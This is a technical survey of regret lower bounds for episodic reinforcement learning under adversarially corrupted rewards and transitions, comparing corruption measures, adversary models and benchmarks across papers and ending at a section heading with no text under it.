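# Regret lower bounds for episodic reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards and transitions

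## What a corruption lower bound claims

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by the rewards its actions bring. Most of its theory assumes that rewards and outcomes come from one fixed set of probabilities, which the agent can discover by repetition. Work on corrupted reinforcement learning drops part of that assumption by letting an adversary falsify a limited amount of the agent's experience while it learns. A regret lower bound for this setting is a theorem that every learning algorithm must lose at least a certain amount of reward in the worst case.

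### The episodic Markov decision process

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent plays K episodes of H steps each. At every step the agent sees which of S states it is in, takes one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

Here is a small case with three states, two actions and three steps. Every episode begins in the state "start".

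| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | 0 | high with probability 0.8, low with probability 0.2 |
| start | right | 0 | high with probability 0.4, low with probability 0.6 |
| high | either | 1 | high |
| low | either | 0 | low |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, so here it is a table with nine entries. There are 2⁹ = 512 deterministic Markov policies, but only the entry for "start" at the first step makes a difference. A history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the episode. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode. Going left has value 1.6, because it reaches "high" with probability 0.8 and then collects 1 at each of the two remaining steps. Going right has value 0.8.

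Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) give these definitions in full in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* and recall that in a fixed MDP some Markov policy attains the highest possible value. An agent that already knows the MDP therefore gains nothing from memory within an episode. A learning algorithm still needs memory across episodes, because it has to choose its behaviour in episode k using what it observed in earlier episodes.

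Regret measures what the learning cost. Write V⋆ for the value of the best policy and V(πₖ) for the value of the policy that the algorithm uses in episode k. Then

Regret(K) = [V⋆ − V(π₁)] + [V⋆ − V(π₂)] + … + [V⋆ − V(π_K)].

An algorithm that goes right in 50 episodes and left in all the others has regret 50 × 0.8 = 40. An episode in which the agent goes left and lands in "low" by bad luck adds no regret, because left was the correct choice.

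The scale of the rewards matters when comparing theorems. With rewards of up to 1 per step, a policy's value can be as high as H. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) caps each reward at 1/H, so the total reward in an episode is at most 1. This scaling alone makes every regret bound in the paper smaller by a factor of H.

### What the adversary can change

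The table above describes the clean MDP, which is fixed. During learning, an adversary can change the rewards the agent receives or the states it moves to. For example, the adversary can make a step in "high" give a reward of 0, or make left lead to "low" more often than it would under the clean transition kernel.

An altered transition changes the agent's actual state. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024), the adversary observes the state and action, then replaces the transition kernel for that step. The agent moves to a state drawn from the replacement kernel and continues the episode from there.

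The agent sees only the altered outcome. Suppose it goes left, the adversary sends it to "low", and it receives no reward. The clean MDP produces the same episode one time in five, so the agent cannot detect the attack from that episode. A falsified reward may look odd if "high" has always given a reward of 1 before, but the agent cannot tell which of the conflicting observations is false.

Regret is usually defined in terms of the clean MDP. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) score every policy by its value in the clean MDP, even in episodes where the adversary interfered. Corruption therefore increases regret only when false data lead the algorithm to make worse choices.

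### For every algorithm, some problem and some attack

Suppose the agent is either in the example MDP or in its mirror image, where left and right are swapped. In each of the first C episodes, the adversary replaces the better action's probabilities (0.8 and 0.2) with the worse action's (0.4 and 0.6). Both actions then behave identically in both MDPs, so the agent can't learn from those episodes which MDP it is in.

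Let C be the number of episodes in which the adversary is active, and let n be the average number of these in which a given algorithm goes right. The observations have the same distribution in both MDPs, so n is the same in both. The algorithm loses 0.8n in the original MDP and 0.8(C − n) in the mirror image, where going left is the mistake. These losses add up to 0.8C, so the algorithm loses at least 0.4C in at least one of the MDPs, which is a complete corruption lower bound.

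The general form is the same:

*For every learning algorithm there are a clean MDP and an attack within budget C such that Regret(K) is at least a constant times f(S, A, H, C), provided K is large enough.*

The theorem allows the hard MDP to depend on the algorithm, because no single MDP is hard for every algorithm. An algorithm that always goes left, without learning anything, has zero regret in the original example but high regret in its mirror image. A proof therefore needs a family of MDPs that look alike under attack but have different best actions.

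An upper bound reverses the quantifiers: one algorithm keeps regret below some amount for every MDP and every attack within the budget. When the upper and lower bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case regret in that setting is known up to those factors. An algorithm whose regret was provably below the lower bound for every MDP and attack in the setting would refute that bound.

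Showing that one particular algorithm fails is a much weaker result than a lower bound. The early examples come from multi-armed bandits, which are MDPs with one state and one step, and whose actions are called arms. Active arm elimination, a standard bandit method, tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward falls clearly below another's. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an adversary can get the best arm dropped by corrupting only about log K rounds at the outset, after which the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to K. This is a defect of the method, and the same paper fixes it.

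*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) contains all three kinds of result, for A arms and total corruption C. It proves that any algorithm must have regret of at least order C, even if it is given C in advance. It also proves that corruption adds at most order AC to the regret of its own algorithm, BARBAR, and gives an example in which BARBAR does lose order AC. In the example, one arm has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and the adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout one of BARBAR's epochs, which lasts about C rounds. All the arms then look equally good, so BARBAR spends about C rounds on each of them in the next epoch and loses roughly (A − 1)C. This example gives a lower bound of order AC for BARBAR only, not for every algorithm. The paper lists the gap between C and AC as an open question.

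Some lower bounds apply only to algorithms that meet a condition, so readers should check which algorithms a bound covers. In 2018 Lykouris and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order log K on clean two-armed problems must have regret of order C on some corrupted one. They needed the condition because their main definition of regret counts falsified rewards as earned, and under that definition algorithms built for fully adversarial rewards can hold regret to order √K at any level of corruption. They note that if falsified rewards do not count, no algorithm can avoid regret of order C.

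A lower bound also depends on the adversary it assumes. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order CA, even in the bandit case with C known. Yet Gupta and colleagues had earlier described a method for known C whose regret is only of order C plus the regret it would have without corruption. The two results are compatible because they assume different adversaries. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the adversary acts after seeing which arm the agent chose, and only the rounds it alters count toward C. Gupta and colleagues' adversary must choose its corruptions before seeing the arm. Such differences in timing and in how corruption is counted explain much of the apparent disagreement between papers.

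### Sampling noise, corruption and the number of episodes

The agent incurs some regret from learning even without an adversary. Suppose the two actions at "start" led to "high" with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 + ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. If ε is about 1/√K, the agent still cannot reliably tell them apart after K episodes. It loses an amount of order ε in a large share of those episodes, so its total loss is of order √K. For general MDPs with rewards of up to 1 per step, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that this part of the regret is at least of order √(H³SAK) if the kernel may differ from step to step, and √(H²SAK) if it is the same at every step.

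Corruption adds to regret differently from random noise. After n tries of an arm, noise leaves an error of about 1/√n in its average reward, and an adversary with budget C can shift that average by a further C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore repair active arm elimination by widening its margin of error to the sum of the two, with a logarithmic factor on the first. To rule out an arm whose average reward is Δ below the best, both errors must fall below Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² tries for the noise and about C/Δ for the corruption. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about 1/Δ from noise and C from corruption. The corruption term does not depend on Δ, so it remains on easy problems, where the noise term shrinks to a logarithm of K.

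Papers often leave implicit the step that combines two lower bounds into a sum. One construction forces regret of at least a without corruption, and another forces at least b with corruption C. An adversary with budget C can also choose to corrupt nothing, so both constructions apply to any algorithm. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least the larger of a and b, which is at least (a + b)/2. Hence two separate proofs are enough for a lower bound of order √K + C, and no single problem has to be hard in both ways.

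The proviso that K be large enough is easy to overlook. If an episode is worth at most 1, regret after K episodes cannot exceed K, so a claim that every algorithm loses order CA must be false when K is much smaller than CA. Wu and colleagues require K ≥ 2CA, and their argument has two cases:

- If the algorithm tries every arm at least C times, it has spent at least (A − 1)C rounds on bad arms, and that is already a loss of order CA.
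- If it tries some arm fewer than C times, the good arm could have been that one, with the adversary falsifying its reward at every try and staying within budget. The algorithm then wastes nearly all K rounds.

The second case gives a loss of order K, and the condition on K ensures that this is no smaller than CA.

The corruption bound also stops being informative when K is too large, although the theorem remains true. In a bandit, the noise term is of order √(AK), which exceeds CA once K passes C²A. With ten arms and a budget of 100, and ignoring constants, the corruption bound holds from about 2,000 rounds onwards and is the larger of the two terms until about 100,000. After that, an algorithm's unavoidable losses come mostly from ordinary noise.

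### Where the question came from

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the corrupted bandit in 2018 to model problems such as click fraud, fake reviews and spam. In one example, a bot repeatedly triggers a rival's advertisement without clicking on it, to make it seem unpopular. Most of the data in such systems follow a stable pattern, and they wanted algorithms that exploit the pattern and whose performance worsens only gradually as the falsified share grows. Their regret bound multiplies the corruption level by the regret incurred without corruption. A year later, Gupta, Koren and Talwar proved a bound that adds the two terms instead.

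In November 2019, *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first treatment of episodic problems with many states in which the adversary may corrupt both rewards and transitions. This is harder than the bandit case because the agent has to learn the transition kernel from data that may be false, and because the number of possible courses of action grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Corruption again multiplied the √K term in the algorithm's regret bound, and Chen and colleagues removed the multiplication in 2021. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (February 2026) describes regret of order √K plus the total corruption of rewards and transitions as achievable against the clean benchmark, up to terms that do not depend on K, and credits Wu and colleagues with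 the matching lower bound.

That summary leaves out S, A and H, which cause most of the difficulty in deriving or checking a bound. We start with the unit of corruption and the benchmark, because changing either can add or remove a factor of A or H. We then present the tabular construction, which hides one good action among all the states and actions, and extend it to every stage of the horizon. With this construction, we can examine why corrupted transitions may cause more regret than corrupted rewards, and which terms in the known upper bounds come from the algorithm rather than the problem. We then turn to function approximation, where a dimension replaces the number of states and actions, and finally to the case where corruption is unlimited and every transition may be adversarial.

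## Choosing how to count corruption and what to compare the learner with

"Regret is at least of order C" could mean, for example, that the agent loses one unit of reward per falsified episode or per unit of shifted probability. The meaning depends on the unit of C, what the adversary sees before it acts, which policy is the benchmark, and how large the rewards can be. Papers differ on all of these points, though most use the same symbol C.

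### The unit of corruption

Let R(s,a) be the clean mean reward for action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) the clean probability of then moving to s′. At step h of episode k, the adversary replaces them with Rₖₕ and Pₖₕ.

The crudest unit is the corrupted episode. In their work on episodic problems, Lykouris and colleagues set cₖ = 1 if the adversary corrupts episode k and cₖ = 0 if it leaves the episode alone, so that

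C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K.

Corrupting an episode adds 1 to C, whether the adversary replaces the whole MDP for that episode, with different rewards and transitions at every step, or makes a trivial change. If it shifts a single probability by 0.001 in each of 100,000 episodes, C is 100,000 and an upper bound of order C is useless, although the shifts add up to only 100.

Chen and colleagues add up the sizes of the alterations instead, and they keep rewards and transitions apart:

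Cʳ = Σₖ Σₕ max over (s,a) of |Rₖₕ(s,a) − R(s,a)|

Cᵖ = Σₖ Σₕ max over (s,a) of ‖Pₖₕ(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a)‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ denotes the sum of absolute differences over all next states, which is twice the total variation distance. One episode can add at most 2H to Cᵖ. At the first step, the maximum is over actions only, since every episode begins in the same state. They total transition corruption separately because they regard altered transitions as the main difficulty in reinforcement learning.

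Wei, Dann and Zimmert fold both kinds of corruption into one number in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They use the Bellman operator, which takes a value V(s′) for every next state and works backwards to a value for each state and action:

(𝒯V)(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Write 𝒯ₖ for the same operator with the rewards and transitions of episode k. The corruption in that episode is then

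cₖ = H × max over (s,a), and over all V with values between 0 and 1, of |(𝒯V)(s,a) − (𝒯ₖV)(s,a)|.

The maximum measures how much the adversary can change a one-step calculation of value. An episode has H steps, so multiplying by H ensures that cₖ is at least as large as the change in any policy's value. It also means that corruption at a single step counts as much as the same corruption at every step.

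Wei and colleagues then total the cₖ in two ways. The first is the plain sum, and the second is √(K Σₖ cₖ²), which is K times the root mean square and connects their results to earlier work on slightly wrong models. The two totals are equal if the adversary spreads its corruption evenly across episodes, and otherwise the second is larger. For example, if K = 10,000 and cₖ = 0.01 in every episode, both totals are 100. If cₖ is instead 1 for 100 of the episodes and 0 for the rest, the plain sum is still 100, but the second total is 1,000.

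Ye and colleagues measure relative changes in probability. Their rewards are known and uncorrupted, so C covers transitions only, and the clean kernel may differ from step to step. If the agent visits the pair (s,a) at step h of episode k, the corruption there is

cₖₕ = max over s′ with Pₕ(s′|s,a) > 0 of |Pₖₕ(s′|s,a) / Pₕ(s′|s,a) − 1|.

The corruption level C is the smallest number such that Σₖ cₖₕ ≤ C for every step h. So C is a budget per step, and the total corruption over all H steps can reach HC.

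Their definition has an equal-support condition, which requires the clean and altered kernels to give positive probability to exactly the same next states. The adversary can make a next state more or less likely, but it can't send the agent somewhere that was impossible under the clean kernel. It therefore can't corrupt the transitions of a deterministic MDP. Making a rare next state more likely also counts as a large corruption. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as 10 in this unit, while the total variation distance is only 0.1.

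### One altered transition in every unit

Suppose an action leads to the state "high" with probability 3/4 and to "low" with probability 1/4. At one step of one episode, the adversary swaps these probabilities.

- The total variation distance is ½(|3/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 3/4|) = 1/2, so the summed absolute difference is 1.
- The relative change is |(1/4)/(3/4) − 1| = 2/3 for "high" and |(3/4)/(1/4) − 1| = 2 for "low". The likelihood-ratio level is the larger of these, 2.
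- The expected next value falls from ¾V(high) + ¼V(low) to ¼V(high) + ¾V(low). The swap therefore causes a Bellman error of ½[V(high) − V(low)].

The Bellman error depends on how much the two states differ in value. It is 1/2 if "high" is worth 1 and "low" is worth 0, and 0 if they are worth the same. Wei and colleagues avoid this dependence by using the V that makes the error largest, so the swap always counts as H/2 in their measure.

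| Unit | Cost of the swap | Number of swaps within a budget of 100, if H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes (Lykouris and colleagues) | 1 | 100, in separate episodes |
| Total variation distance | 1/2 | 200 |
| Summed absolute difference (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 100 |
| H times the largest Bellman gap (Wei and colleagues) | H/2 | 20, in separate episodes |
| Likelihood-ratio level (Ye and colleagues) | 2 | 50 at each step |

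So the adversary can repeat this attack in 20 or 200 episodes with the same nominal budget, depending on how corruption is counted. The factor H in the Bellman unit matters, while the factor of 2 between total variation and summed absolute difference is harmless.

The definition of the likelihood-ratio unit divides the altered probability by the clean one, but the proof of Ye and colleagues' lower bound divides the clean probability by the altered one. Both methods give 2 for this swap. They differ for the attack in the opening example, which replaced 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.6. There, the definition gives 0.6/0.2 − 1 = 2, while the inverted ratio gives 0.8/0.4 − 1 = 1. Anyone who adapts the proof to other probabilities should therefore recompute the amount of corruption from the definition.

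For every attack, total variation distance is at most half the likelihood-ratio level, because it equals half the average relative change, weighted by the clean probabilities. An attack within a likelihood-ratio budget of C at some step is therefore within a total variation budget of C/2 at that step, so a lower bound proved for the first budget also holds for the second. A lower bound proved for a total variation budget need not carry over to likelihood ratio, because an attack with small total variation can have an arbitrarily large likelihood-ratio level or violate the equal-support condition.

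### What the adversary knows and what it pays for

A strong adversary sees the agent's action before deciding whether to corrupt that step, and it pays only for the pair that the agent visits. A weak adversary fixes its alterations for all actions before the agent acts, and it pays for the largest of them, whether or not the agent ever runs into it. Write cₖₕ(s,a) for the size of the alteration at a pair, in whichever unit, and (sₖₕ, aₖₕ) for the pair that the agent visits. The two budgets are

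strong: C = Σₖ Σₕ cₖₕ(sₖₕ, aₖₕ)

weak: C = Σₖ Σₕ max over (s,a) of cₖₕ(s,a).

Suppose a bandit has ten arms, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The adversary hides the good arm by setting its reward to 0, which uses 1 unit of its budget of 100 each time. A strong adversary uses its budget only when the agent plays the good arm, so it can falsify the first 100 plays of that arm. An agent that plays the arms in turn needs 1,000 rounds to make those 100 plays. A weak adversary uses 1 unit in every round, including the nine in ten when the agent plays another arm, so its budget runs out after 100 rounds. The factor A in the lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved for bandits comes from this difference.

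Against a weak adversary the same idea still gives a bound of order C. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) gives an example whose arms are the points of the interval from 0 to 1. The rewards form a peak of height 1/2, at the point 1/4 in one version of the problem and at 3/4 in the other. Each round, the adversary reduces every arm's reward to 0. This uses 0.5 of the budget C, the largest reduction at any single point, so the attack lasts 2C rounds. During the attack the agent learns nothing about which half of the interval contains the peak. In at least one version it must spend about half of those rounds on the wrong side, losing 1/2 each time. The bound is only of order C even though there are infinitely many arms.

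The definitions above link when the adversary moves to what counts as corruption. Papers sometimes set these two conditions separately, and then relaxing either one is enough to make the adversary strong for the purpose of hiding an action.

Suppose corruption is counted at the worst state-action pair, but the adversary sees the action before it acts. It can then alter the pair the agent has just chosen and leave the others alone, so the worst pair is the visited pair. Chen and colleagues allow for this. Their formulas contain a maximum over all pairs, but they study both a "cheated" adversary, which may act after seeing the state and action at each step, and a "non-cheated" one, which must act before seeing the deterministic policy the agent has drawn.

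Now suppose the adversary commits before the agent acts, but C counts only corruption at the visited pair. The adversary can set the good arm's reward to 0 in every round, and this adds to C only when the agent plays that arm. The adversary is weak only if it commits first and C also counts changes the agent doesn't see. Classifying a setting therefore requires both the order of play and the formula for C.

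In Ye and colleagues' setting, both point to a strong adversary. Their lower-bound attack uses the swap from the worked example. It makes the swap only when the agent plays the hidden action and the corruption used so far at that step is at most C − 2. Another swap then can't exceed the budget, so the attack stays within C on every run. A proof needs some such stopping rule because the amount of corruption an adaptive adversary would otherwise use is random.

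The adversary's power also depends on whether the agent randomises. In the episodic setting of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary sees the agent's randomised policy for the coming episode, but not the actions drawn from it. If an algorithm never randomises, an adversary who knows the algorithm and the history can work out the next action in advance. In a bandit, such an adversary is effectively as powerful as a strong one, even if it formally moves first, so an algorithm has to randomise to avoid the factor A. In an MDP, the adversary still doesn't know which state the agent will reach.

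A strong adversary can carry out any weak adversary's attack without using more corruption. Lower bounds therefore carry over from weak adversaries to strong ones, and upper bounds from strong to weak, but neither carries over in the opposite direction.

### The benchmark policy

Most corruption papers compare the agent with the best policy in the clean MDP, and the regret formula in the opening section does the same. The main alternative scores every policy on the episodes as the adversary altered them. Let Vₖ(π) be the value of policy π in the altered MDP of episode k. Then

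Regret on the played sequence = max over π of Σₖ [Vₖ(π) − Vₖ(πₖ)].

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, with losses in place of rewards. The definition is the usual one in online learning, where there may be no clean problem to compare against. It requires an adversary who commits in advance to what every action would do, because otherwise Vₖ(π) has no definite value for a policy that the agent did not follow. In the paper's setting, the environment fixes all transitions and losses before learning begins.

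A lower bound can disappear when regret is measured on the sequence of MDPs actually played instead of on the uncorrupted MDP. In the opening example, choosing the wrong action reduced the value of an episode from 1.6 to 0.8. Left and right behaved identically in C episodes, so in one of the two mirror-image MDPs the agent lost at least 0.4C, half of 0.8C, over those episodes. Measured on the played sequence, the agent lost nothing in them, because both actions led to "high" with probability 0.4 and no fixed policy could have done better.

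For corrupted rewards, the difference extends beyond this one example. Jin and colleagues prove that regret of order √K + Cᵖ is achievable on the played sequence however large the reward corruption is, while a term of order Cʳ is unavoidable against the clean benchmark. They also note that the two regrets differ by at most order Cᵖ + Cʳ, leaving out factors of H. If rewards are at most 1 per step, altering an episode changes any policy's value by at most the reward corruption plus H times the total variation distance, summed over steps. This change can affect both the benchmark policy's value and the agent's, so the two regrets differ by at most 2Cʳ + HCᵖ, where Cᵖ uses the summed absolute difference (twice the total variation distance).

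An upper bound still holds after this conversion, with an extra additive term. A lower bound of order C may become trivial if the conversion subtracts a term that is also of order C.

Jin and colleagues define Cᵖ using the formula of Chen and colleagues, but they measure distance from whichever fixed kernel makes the total smallest, so no clean kernel has to be named beforehand. Suppose the adversary applies the 3/4-to-1/4 swap in 900 of 1,000 episodes. The corruption is 900 when measured from the clean kernel. It is only 100 when measured from the best-fitting kernel, which is the swapped one, because only the 100 untouched episodes differ from it.

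The class of benchmark policies also matters when regret is measured on the played sequence. Some Markov policy is always optimal in a single clean MDP, but this need not hold for a sequence of different MDPs, so *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* defines one regret against the best Markov policy and another against the best history-dependent policy. Suppose the first move leads to state u in odd episodes and to state v in even ones, and both then lead to w. From w, left reaches the rewarding state in odd episodes, and right does so in even ones. A policy that remembers whether it passed through u or v earns 1 in every episode. A Markov policy must act the same way at w regardless of the earlier state, so it earns 1/2 per episode on average. Over K episodes the two benchmarks differ by K/2. The best history-dependent policy always earns at least as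 much as the best Markov policy, so lower bounds for Markov regret also apply to history-dependent regret.

There is an even more demanding comparison, which gives the benchmark a fresh optimal policy in every episode:

Σₖ [max over π of Vₖ(π) − Vₖ(πₖ)].

Researchers in non-stationary reinforcement learning call this kind of quantity dynamic regret. Lykouris and colleagues start from this formula in the episodic setting, bound it by the clean regret plus CH, and then work with the clean regret. They use an example with H separate bandits, one per step, to show that the extra CH is unavoidable. In each of C episodes, the adversary sets the reward at each step to 0 for every action except the one the agent is least likely to take. The agent then loses an amount of order CH even if it knows the clean MDP perfectly, so this loss does not come from learning from false data.

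### The scale of the rewards

Lykouris and colleagues allow rewards of up to 1 at each step, so an episode's total reward can reach H, and Chen and colleagues also cap the total at H. Wei and colleagues cap each reward at 1/H, so the total is at most 1. Ye and colleagues require only that the total be at most 1.

The last two conventions differ slightly. In Ye and colleagues' hard example, the agent gets its entire reward of 1 at the final step, which a cap of 1/H per step forbids. The example is easy to fix by having the good final state give a reward of 1/H at every remaining step. An agent that gets there in the first half of the episode still collects about 1/2 or more, so the change weakens the lower bound by only a constant factor.

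Changing the scale of total reward from 1 to H multiplies regret by H. It also multiplies reward corruption by H, because reward corruption is a difference between rewards. Transition corruption measured in probabilities does not change. A lower bound of αCʳ + βCᵖ on the small scale therefore becomes αCʳ + HβCᵖ on the large one. For example, the swap of 3/4 and 1/4 has a total variation distance of 1/2 on either scale, but the later rewards that depend on it can be worth 1 on the small scale and H on the large one.

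### Where comparisons go wrong

The settings discussed so far differ as follows.

| Work | What C counts | Adversary | Benchmark | Largest total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (episodic) | Corrupted episodes | Sees the randomised policy, not the drawn actions | Clean MDP, after paying CH | H |
| Chen and colleagues | Reward and transition changes separately, at the worst pair | Strong and weak versions | Clean MDP | H |
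| Wei and colleagues | H times the largest Bellman gap | Weak | Clean MDP | 1 |
| Ye and colleagues | Relative probability changes at visited pairs, separately for each step | Strong | Clean MDP | 1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Transition changes from the best-fitting kernel, at the worst pair | Weak | Best fixed policy on the played sequence | H |

The safest way to carry a lower bound from one row to another is to list what the adversary alters, total those changes in the new unit, and recompute the regret under the new benchmark and reward scale. Simply substituting one C for another in the formula makes consistent results appear to contradict each other.

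Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measure corruption differently, so their bounds can't be compared directly. Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 with a four-state MDP that has d actions, where C is a budget for each step. Wu and colleagues have an algorithm whose corruption term is CSA, up to logarithmic factors including those in H, where C is the number of corrupted episodes. If the two Cs were the same, then with S = 4 and A = d the lower bound would exceed the upper bound for large H. In the hard example, an episode offers at most one chance to attack, and each attack uses 2 units of the budget, so the adversary corrupts at most N = (H − 2)C/2 episodes over the steps that the proof uses. In terms of N, the lower bound is (d − 1)N/32, which doesn't grow with H and doesn't conflict with the upper bound.

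Another apparent conflict comes from the reward scale. Wu and colleagues' term for ordinary sampling noise is √(SAK), again up to logarithms, which is smaller than Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' lower bound of order √(H²SAK). But the lower bound allows rewards of up to 1 per step. If the whole episode is worth at most 1, the bound shrinks by a factor of H to √(SAK), and the two results agree.

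The unit used to count corruption can also hide a factor of H. Wei and colleagues' headline regret bound, of order √K + C, omits the dependence on S, A and H, some of which is inside C. If an adversary makes the swap from the worked example at one step in each of N episodes, Wei and colleagues' C is NH/2, while the total variation distance adds up to N/2. A reader who takes their C for a total variation budget will think the guarantee is H times stronger than it is.

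Mixing up benchmarks is harder to spot because it leaves no extra factor in the bound. Jin and colleagues' regret of √K + Cᵖ has no reward-corruption term, but it doesn't contradict lower bounds of order Cʳ that compare the learner with the best clean policy, because it measures regret on the played sequence. In the same run, an agent's regret on the played sequence can stay near √K while the agent falls behind the best clean policy by an amount of order Cʳ.

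## The tabular bound: hiding one good action among all states and actions

In a tabular MDP, what the agent learns about one state-action pair need not help it with any other, and a strong adversary can exploit this. Suppose one pair is better than all the rest, and the adversary makes it look like the others whenever the agent tries it. The agent can rule out a pair only after trying it more times than the adversary's budget would have allowed it to falsify the results. The agent has to do this for many pairs, and nearly all of those tries go to inferior ones.

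Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove the single-state case in full. They take A versions of a noiseless bandit with A arms. In version i, arm i has reward ε and every other arm has reward 0. The adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 whenever the agent pulls it. It can change rewards by C in total, so it can do this C/ε times. After about CA/(2ε) rounds, the agent has pulled at least half the arms no more than C/ε times each, and any of them could be the good one. In one of those versions, the agent has pulled the wrong arm in nearly every round, losing ε each time, or about CA/2 in total. This total doesn't depend on ε because a smaller gap takes longer to find but reduces the loss from each wrong pull.

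### From arms to states

In an MDP, the agent must reach a state before it can try any action there, so the hard example needs a route to every state, which a tree provides.

1. Every episode starts at the root. Each action leads with certainty to a different branch, until the agent arrives at one of L leaves.
2. At the leaf the agent takes one of A actions, collects a reward and moves to a resting state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.
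3. There are N = LA pairs of a leaf and an action. In the MDP Mᵢ, pair i has reward 1 and the other N − 1 pairs have reward 0.
4. When the agent tries pair i, the adversary changes the reward from 1 to 0. It does this the first C times and then stops.

The agent may know the whole tree, the budget C, the adversary's plan and that exactly one state-action pair gives a reward, and be missing only the index i of that pair.

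The agent can't work out i because Mᵢ at first looks identical to M₀, an MDP with the same tree, no adversary, and a reward of 0 everywhere. If any coin flips the algorithm makes are fixed in advance, the agent sees the same things in Mᵢ as in M₀, and so acts the same way, until it tries pair i for the (C + 1)th time. This holds for every i, so one run on M₀ gives the agent's behaviour in each of the N problems until it finds the good pair.

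In that run, list the pairs in the order in which they reach C + 1 tries. When the jth pair on the list gets there, at least j(C + 1) episodes have gone by. If that pair is the good one, the agent has spent C + 1 episodes on it and at least (j − 1)(C + 1) on bad pairs, losing 1 each time. The good pair could be at any of the N positions, so the average regret over the N problems is at least

(1/N) × [0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)] × (C + 1) = (N − 1)(C + 1)/2.

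If the good pair never reaches C + 1 tries, the agent loses at least K − C, which is more than any term in the sum when K ≥ N(C + 1). For a randomised algorithm, the same inequality holds after averaging over its random choices. At least one of the N problems must have regret at least as large as the average, which completes the proof.

This attack can't give a better constant, because an agent loses exactly (N − 1)(C + 1)/2 on average if it tries the pairs in random order, C + 1 times each, and stops when it sees a reward.

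About one in A of the S states is a fork in the tree, so at least roughly half are leaves. N is therefore of order SA, and the regret is of order CSA. The agent needs about log S/log A steps to reach the leaves, so the horizon must be at least that long.

The factor S appears because the tree lets the agent choose which leaf to visit, so all N pairs act like the arms of one large bandit. If each episode instead began in a random state, with no way of moving to another, mistakes would cause loss only in the state that contains the good pair. The agent would have just A actions to search through there, and the attack would force a loss of order CA. Giving every state its own good action wouldn't restore the factor S, because the adversary would have to split its budget among the states. A proof that places independent bandits in S states and multiplies by S without checking the budget is therefore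 wrong.

### Forty pairs and a budget of 50

With S = 10 leaf states, A = 4 actions and C = 50 corrupted episodes, there are 40 state-action pairs. The agent has to try each pair 51 times before dismissing it, so dismissing all of them takes 40 × 51 = 2,040 episodes.

The average loss over the 40 possible positions of the good pair is 39 × 51/2 = 994.5. Without an adversary, one try per pair would be enough, and the average loss would be 19.5. The 50 falsified rewards therefore increase the agent's average loss by 975.

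A tree with ten leaves and four branches at each fork also needs three forks and a resting state, for 14 states in all. If S = 10 counts every state, the tree can have only seven leaves, which give 28 pairs, and the average loss falls to 27 × 51/2 = 688.5. This changes the constant in the bound but not its order.

The full bound applies only when K is at least N(C + 1), which is 2,040 episodes here. Without this condition, it would imply a loss of 994.5 over 500 episodes worth at most 1 each, which is impossible. For shorter runs, the counting argument still gives a weaker bound. In 500 episodes the agent can rule out nine pairs, and its average loss over the 40 problems is at least 432. In runs this short, regret grows almost in proportion to K, and a larger corruption budget would hardly change it. Ye and colleagues place a similar condition on their lower bound, requiring K to be at least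 of order dCH + H².

As in the bandit case, ordinary sampling noise eventually outgrows the corruption term, here at about K = C²SA = 100,000, ignoring constants.

### The same attack by a weak adversary

To hide pair i, a weak adversary must set that pair's reward to 0 in every episode, at a cost of 1 each time, so the attack ends after C episodes. During those episodes the agent sees what it would see in M₀. It makes C tries, and these add up to C over all pairs, so the good pair gets C/N of them on average over the N problems. The average regret is therefore at least

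C − C/N = C(1 − 1/N).

This bound is of order C and holds whenever K ≥ C. With 40 state-action pairs and C = 50, the bound is 48.75, compared with 975 for the strong adversary with the same nominal budget.

The most common mistake in adapting the hiding argument is to measure corruption as if the adversary were weak and still claim the factor SA. If a proof defines C with a maximum over all pairs and has the adversary commit in advance, counting only the visits to the hidden pair understates the corruption by a factor of about N.

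For bandits, no better attack by the weak adversary can restore the lost factor of A. Wang and colleagues find that, when the learner knows the budget, the corruption term is of order CA against the strong adversary but only of order C against the weak one. In tabular MDPs, the upper bound in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which is of order √K + C ignoring factors of S, A and H, is also linear in C.

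### The theorem of Wu and colleagues, and CR-MVP

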